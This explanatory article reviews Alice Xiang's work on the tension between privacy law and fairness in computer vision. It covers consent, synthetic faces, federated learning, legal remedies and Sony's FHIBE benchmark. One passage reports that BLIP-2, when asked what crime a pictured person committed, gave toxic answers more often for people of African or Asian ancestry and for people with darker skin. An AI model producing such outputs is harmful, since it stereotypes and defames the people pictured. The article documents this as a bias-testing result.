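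The people pictured also can't judge a use that nobody has thought of yet, so companies tend to ask for broad permission to develop any computer vision system. That is nearly the opposite of what participatory design promises. Participatory design fits better where the task is specific, or where a developer needs to fill a known gap in the data without exploiting the group concerned. The Texas exemption moves away from participation, since a developer who qualifies doesn't need to ask the people pictured.

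### A trusted third party

Xiang is more hopeful about having images collected by an organisation that people trust more than they trust technology companies. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns had proposed a third party that would hold sensitive attribute data for bias checks. Xiang would extend the idea to images, with companies, research institutions or governments jointly paying for them.

The argument is partly about fixed costs. A consent form that complies with the law in many countries costs the same to write for a thousand images as for a million. A system that lets people withdraw their pictures and see how others use them is expensive for a university but affordable for an organisation that serves hundreds of developers. The public could also compare companies' own practices with the organisation's standards.

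It is hard to say who should collect the images. A government agency is not necessarily a safe choice, because NIST has tested facial recognition on police mugshots and on images of exploited children. Xiang suggests that a new body may be necessary, or that a non-profit could do it, as Mozilla has done with voice recordings. Either would probably take years to set up and would still struggle to obtain candid pictures from all over the world. Companies would also still need some pictures of their own. A system that detects shoplifting, for example, needs footage of people shoplifting and of people shopping honestly.

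Collecting the images can itself be hard, as Microsoft found. In 2020 it launched Trove, a platform for collecting images responsibly from crowd workers. Trove had gathered just over 60,000 images when Microsoft closed it in November 2021, or about 44 for each of the 1,350 subgroups in Xiang's example of a balanced data set. This suggests that good intentions and a large company's resources are not enough. It does not show that people would refuse a body they trusted more, since Trove belonged to a technology company and Xiang does not say why it closed. Xiang's own team later built FHIBE with consent, but also within a single company.

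The EU's new rule, Article 4a, forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, so an outside body could not rely on it to pass people's racial data to the companies whose systems need testing. That body might instead run the tests itself and report only the results, or rely on people's explicit consent under the GDPR.

### Blurring, synthetic faces and federated learning

Developers can protect people's privacy by hiding parts of an image, but the more they hide, the less a model can generally learn from it. Blurring faces makes people harder to recognise, but someone may still be able to reconstruct the original. Removing faces completely gives more protection, but makes the images useless for training a system that works with faces.

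Blurring also creates what Xiang calls a "catch-22", because software has to process a face to blur it. For example, the team behind ImageNet, a large image collection widely used in computer vision research, blurred the faces in the set of 1.5 million images with help from Amazon's Rekognition software, according to Biometric Update's *ImageNet database blurs images used for facial recognition training in privacy effort*. BIPA might require consent for such processing. *Zellmer* may have eased this problem, since software can find and blur a face without identifying anyone.

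Synthetic images could reduce the need for real photographs. Typically, a company makes 3D scans of a small number of people, and a generative model then changes their features or invents new people. A developer could in principle request exactly the kinds of images its dataset lacks, such as older women outdoors, seen from the side.

Xiang's main objection is that a model that generates synthetic faces has usually been trained on images of many real people, so the question of consent arises at that earlier stage. EU guidelines on scraping exclude systems that collect faces to train models that generate fictitious people, although the GDPR still applies. A generator can also pass on the biases in its training data. Researchers found, for instance, that making a synthetic person's hair longer also made the face more feminine, and that some generators exaggerated masculine features and fair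 skin. If a company instead scans only a few people and varies their features, the results may not cover the real range of human faces.

In 2022 Xiang also thought that synthetic people still looked artificial, an objection that has since weakened. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained recognition models on synthetic sets of 4 million and 12 million images. On average these models were more accurate than one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a standard set of about half a million real photographs. But they also found that models trained on synthetic identities were more biased than models trained on real ones. That is a serious drawback for Xiang's purposes, because the reason for collecting more faces was to reduce bias.

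Federated learning uses real photographs but leaves them on their owners' phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's photographs and sends the changes in the model to the company, which combines them with those from other phones. Someone might be happy for their photographs to improve Apple's photo-sorting software, for example, without wanting Apple to have them. Federated learning doesn't help people who object to the technology itself.

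Federated learning may not protect the company from a lawsuit either. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2021), Apple argued that BIPA did not apply to face data stored on users' devices. The federal court rejected this argument because BIPA covers companies that "possess" biometric data, and the plaintiffs had alleged that Apple alone controlled the databases. The case was at an early stage and did not concern federated learning, but Xiang takes it as a sign that keeping data on the phone would not necessarily satisfy the law.

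### A right not to be mis-seen

The last proposal would give people a legal claim when a system works badly for them, even if the error causes no arrest or other harm that the law already recognises. Xiang describes two possible forms. One would set a minimum level of performance for every system. The other would prohibit disparate impact, so a system could not work much worse for one group than for others, whether or not anyone intended it.

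The two rules can give different results. NIST's top-performing system had false match rates of about one in 50 for older West African women and one in 15,000 for middle-aged Eastern European men. If the law allowed at most one false match in 1,000, the system would fail because of its rate for the women. If the developer improved that rate to exactly one in 1,000, the system would pass, although the women's rate would still be 15 times the men's. A disparate impact rule could forbid that gap, but a company could also comply by making the system worse for the men. A law might therefore need both rules.

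Xiang considers enforcing such a right through audits by a government agency or lawsuits by individuals. An advantage of audits is that an auditor can compare results across groups, whereas a customer whose face doesn't open a door can't tell whether the product is biased or works poorly for everyone. Lawsuits would work better if companies had to publish their systems' results for each demographic group or, failing that, describe their data, labelling and tests.

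Xiang concedes that the right would not solve the problem of consent. It would give companies a stronger reason to collect varied images but would not make it easier to collect them lawfully. A small company could be liable for a biased product and unable to afford the images needed to fix it. So lawmakers would also have to say more clearly what counts as ethical data collection.

The nearest American precedents come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. The system had wrongly flagged customers as past shoplifters or troublemakers, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images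 and the algorithms built from them. The case is fairly close to Xiang's proposal because the FTC treated unreliable recognition of ordinary shoppers as an unfair practice. But the FTC acted against the retailer, not the developer, and the settlement gave customers no general right to equal performance.

A year later the FTC did act against a developer, IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC said the company lacked evidence for this and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. The settlement forbids unsupported claims but does not require the software to be unbiased. As with false advertising suits, a company can avoid this kind of enforcement by making no such claims.

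U.S. federal policy has since moved away from the disparate impact version. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The order does not repeal any statute or stop states from passing their own laws, but it makes the kind of federal audits Xiang had in mind unlikely for now.

Texas rejected most of this approach in the same act that created its exemption for AI training. The act forbids developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Xiang notes that algorithmic bias is typically unintentional, so this rule would miss most of it. Individuals can't sue under the act. The state attorney general can ask a company how it measures performance, but must give it 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. Texas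 has adopted a version of one of Xiang's carve-outs without the right that might have balanced it.

The EU's AI Act gives somewhat more protection. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to correct it. This duty does not give people a right to equal performance, and it does not cover every system. The high-risk category for biometric identification excludes face verification, such as a phone's face lock.

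## How was the article received, and what did Xiang's own dataset later show?

The article drew a modest public response, some of it from Xiang's own employer. Daniel Susser led the discussion of the 2021 draft at We Robot. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, later published an analysis that explains the argument without criticising it. The firm is more optimistic than Xiang about technical fixes, which it calls "inevitable". Xiang also gave an interview to the TWIML AI podcast. In *Privacy vs Fairness in Computer Vision with Alice Xiang*, the host, Charrington, says they also discussed generative AI and how it worsens the problems of collecting data. Sony AI's *When Privacy and Fairness Collide*, a promotional piece, presents a discussion of the article's theme between Sony AI's president and an editor of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

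Published criticism of the article itself is hard to find. The strongest opposing arguments are about the wider question of whether developers should collect more data about people to improve fairness.

### The case against collecting more data

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that collecting demographic data to make algorithms fairer can harm people. They presented the paper a few months before Xiang's article came out, so it isn't a reply. McKane Andrus had led the interview study on missing demographic data, with Xiang as senior author, and the two went on to emphasise different dangers.

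Andrus and Villeneuve write about data on traits such as race, gender and sexuality, not about photographs in particular. They don't oppose all collection, but they want developers to consider several risks first. One is that somebody will reuse the data for another purpose. The US government used prisoners' demographic data and criminal histories to develop PATTERN, a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending and guiding rehabilitation. In March 2020 the federal prison service was told to use it to decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

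Another risk comes from the categories, because the race someone reports on a form may differ from the race other people see. A company that records only self-reported race can miss discrimination based on perceived race.

They also point out that one person's privacy depends on what similar people disclose. Xiang argues that you benefit when a data set contains people like you, even if you are not in it. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that a system can also learn patterns from other people's data and treat you as a "Black woman" or an "Asian man", although you never told it anything. Asking each person in a data set for consent does not protect the rest of the group.

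The surveillance objection follows from this. Andrus and Villeneuve note that disadvantaged communities have repeatedly faced invasive data collection, often in the name of better services, and that calls for fairness data could justify more of it. In facial recognition, the worry is that a system that recognises Black people more accurately also tracks them more accurately. Fixing the bias would also remove one of the best-known arguments against using the system at all.

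Some of the abuse that critics fear has already happened. Xiang mentions Chinese start-ups that built systems to identify ethnic minorities, using face databases of people with criminal records, people with mental illnesses and people who had petitioned the government. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study whose researchers obtained informed consent and then trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. The participants' consent did not protect other Uyghurs from such a model.

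Xiang first replies that police have used facial recognition on people of colour despite its errors. But accuracy could still matter, because police might use a more reliable system more often and courts might trust it more. Better accuracy might prevent some wrongful arrests, but it could also help police identify everyone at a peaceful protest. Xiang accepts part of this objection. She calls moratoriums on police use reasonable and says that banning it would resolve the conflict in policing.

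The second reply is stronger. Much computer vision identifies nobody, including a camera's autofocus and a self-driving car's pedestrian detector. Xiang notes that even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for privacy, does not regard face detection as a significant privacy concern. A pedestrian gains no useful privacy when a car fails to detect them. The reply does not cover every such system, because software that tracks how people move can also recognise them by their walk. The same photographs can also be used to train either a pedestrian detector or a recognition system, so someone has to control how developers use them.

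Xiang's employer, Sony, has an interest in this debate. It makes cameras and computer vision products, so it would benefit from easier access to images of people, and it lacks a social network like Facebook's through which it could more easily get consent. But the article does not simply serve Sony's interests, because Xiang is wary of exceptions to privacy law and the proposed right against being mis-seen would expose manufacturers to new claims. The pedestrian example is also convincing regardless of who employs Xiang.

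### Building an image set with consent

Xiang's team then tried to find out how much a developer could do with consent. The 2023 paper by Andrews and colleagues, with Xiang as last author, sets out rules for image sets used to test systems for bias. Developers should write down their purpose before collecting anything, so that they can't later invent one to suit the data. Everyone pictured should understand what they are agreeing to, agree freely and be able to withdraw. Offering an opt-out from a scraped collection is not enough, because people who don't know they are in it can't ask to be removed.

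Xiang, Andrews and colleagues put many of these rules into practice in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature* in November 2025 along with their image set, FHIBE. The set contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. The team bought the pictures through vendors, but participants could submit photographs they already had, which made the set less staged than one made up of pictures taken to order. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from the pictures. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people pictured was 12 times that.

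According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), participants had to be adults and to answer at least two of three English questions correctly, because the documents were in English. They signed a consent form and learned in advance that their pictures would be public and might be misused, for example to make deepfakes.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, so FHIBE leaves open the loophole that worried Xiang in 2022. Sony promises to handle each request within 30 days. It removes the person's pictures, replaces them with similar ones if possible, publishes a new version and tells users to delete the old one. Withdrawal does not affect anything that other organisations have already derived from the pictures. Sony records who downloads the dataset but doesn't track how they use it, so it has to trust them to delete their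 copies.

Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part, and neither could people in mainland China or in countries under US sanctions. The four states are home to more than a quarter of Americans. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain the choice, but all four states have laws that cover biometric data, so legal caution is the likely reason. If so, this is good evidence for Xiang's view that privacy law gets in the way of fairness work, because Sony excluded these states even though it had signed consent forms and a team of lawyers.

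FHIBE is free for companies and researchers, but they may use it only to test for bias and correct it. They may not train models on it, except tools that detect or reduce bias, and they may not try to identify anyone. The terms also forbid using it to evaluate systems for law enforcement, emotion recognition or detecting suspicious behaviour. These limits partly answer the surveillance objection, although they depend on users following them. They also mean that a company selling facial recognition to the police can't use FHIBE to check whether its product is biased, even though wrongful arrests motivate much of Xiang's argument.

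### What the tests found

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight specific tasks, such as finding faces and verifying identity. They also tested two general models that connect pictures with text. On the specific tasks, the models more often did best for people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They more often did worst for people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern varied from model to model, so a developer can't assume that a new system will have the same weaknesses as an old one.

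Each picture also has detailed labels for things like hairstyle, pose and lighting. The team used these to look for features that might explain the gaps.

| Task | Gap between groups | Feature linked to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a face | Better for people who use "she" than for people who use "he" | Baldness, in one of the models |
| Labelling the parts of a face | Better for younger people | Grey or white facial hair |
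| Verifying identity | Better for people who use "he" | More varied hairstyles among people who use "she" |
| Finding a person | Better for people with darker skin | How much of the body is visible |

The last result conflicts with one from FACET, a test set that Meta released in 2023, as Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* notes. On FACET, models were better at finding people with lighter skin. When Xiang and colleagues compared one model's results only on pictures in which most of the body was visible, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant. A system's apparent bias can therefore depend on the photographs used to test it.

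The hairstyle result complicates Xiang's original argument for collecting more images. In the 2025 paper, her team suggests that a developer could instead make the model better at handling changes of hairstyle. They warn that collecting more pictures of particular groups could worsen their "hypervisibility", the excessive scrutiny that marginalised people already face, and cite the 2022 article for this concern. But in that article Xiang had said that being in a training set does not necessarily bring such scrutiny, and had blamed the way people deploy the systems. Her team now seems to take the objection to collecting more data more seriously. The finding does not refute the original argument, since a model may need more pictures of varied hairstyles to learn to handle them.

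The two general models produced stereotypes as well as errors. CLIP, which chooses the description that best fits a picture, chose a gender-neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if people were male by default. BLIP-2 answers questions about pictures. When the team asked it what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. It should have declined to answer, because nothing in the pictures suggested a crime.

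These results are weak evidence about the latest products, because CLIP dates from 2021, BLIP-2 from 2023, and one of the face verification models from 2015. They mainly show what kinds of bias FHIBE can reveal.

FHIBE is also poorly suited to measuring the large gaps in false positives that NIST found. For verification, the team set each model to wrongly accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people and then measured how often it recognised the same person. The team appears to have done this separately for each group, which would make the false positive rates equal by design.

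Another problem is that the set is small. Ten people with six pictures each give 1,620 pairs of pictures showing different people. A system that wrongly matches one such pair in 15,000 would probably make no mistakes on them, and the same is true of a system with twice that error rate.

### From testing to training

FHIBE shows that a company can collect a varied set of about 10,000 images with consent and use it to find bias, but not that anyone could build a training set this way. The vendors supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Because the team published only 10,318 of them, each published image cost about $30. Checking, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, raising the cost per published image to about $74. That excludes the labor of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked at least part-time on the project over two to three years.

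Many of the rejected images had problems with consent. The team excluded 5,855, about one in five, because of faulty consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848, showing 1,718 people, because it suspected that the sender was not the person pictured. It then chose 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random, searched for their pictures online and found those of 14, or 3.5%. Even FHIBE may therefore include a few people who never agreed to be in it, although these 14 may have submitted photographs of themselves that were already online.

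Paying people fairly may have made this problem worse. Vendors had trouble finding older participants and offered more money for their pictures, which gave people a reason to submit photographs of someone else. The images the team removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, both under-represented in the final set. Stricter checks on consent therefore made the set less balanced, a small example of the conflict Xiang described in 2022.

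People looked at every image in FHIBE, which would be very hard to do for a large training set. MS-Celeb-1M, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs from the web, has about 10 million images, roughly 1,000 times as many. At $30 an image, a consent-based set of that size would cost $300 million, excluding fixed costs. A larger project might pay less per image, but Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find a way to collect images ethically at the scale training requires. Developers can now use FHIBE's consented images to test models trained on images taken without consent, including two of the face verification models Xiang and colleagues tested, which were trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M.

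FHIBE's pictures are also less varied than those on the web. FHIBE scored about 70 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 29 and 42 for two earlier consent-based sets and between 86 and 151 for three sets collected without consent. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture. This probably helps explain why many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped images, and it suggests that a good score on FHIBE may overstate how well a system works on a crowded street.

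Withdrawal is also much simpler for a test set than for a training set. If someone leaves FHIBE, Sony can replace their picture and developers can run the test again. Deleting a picture from a training set does not remove what a model has already learned from it, a problem FHIBE mostly avoids by forbidding training.

Xiang still describes the problem as a trade-off. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, also company promotion, quotes her as saying that AI ethics means "balancing competing priorities", among them privacy, diversity and feasibility. But generative AI makes it harder to defend her 2022 position that the main dangers come from deployment, not training. A generative model can reproduce the likeness of someone whose picture was only in its training data, and Xiang and colleagues cite this risk to participants as one reason for the ban on training.
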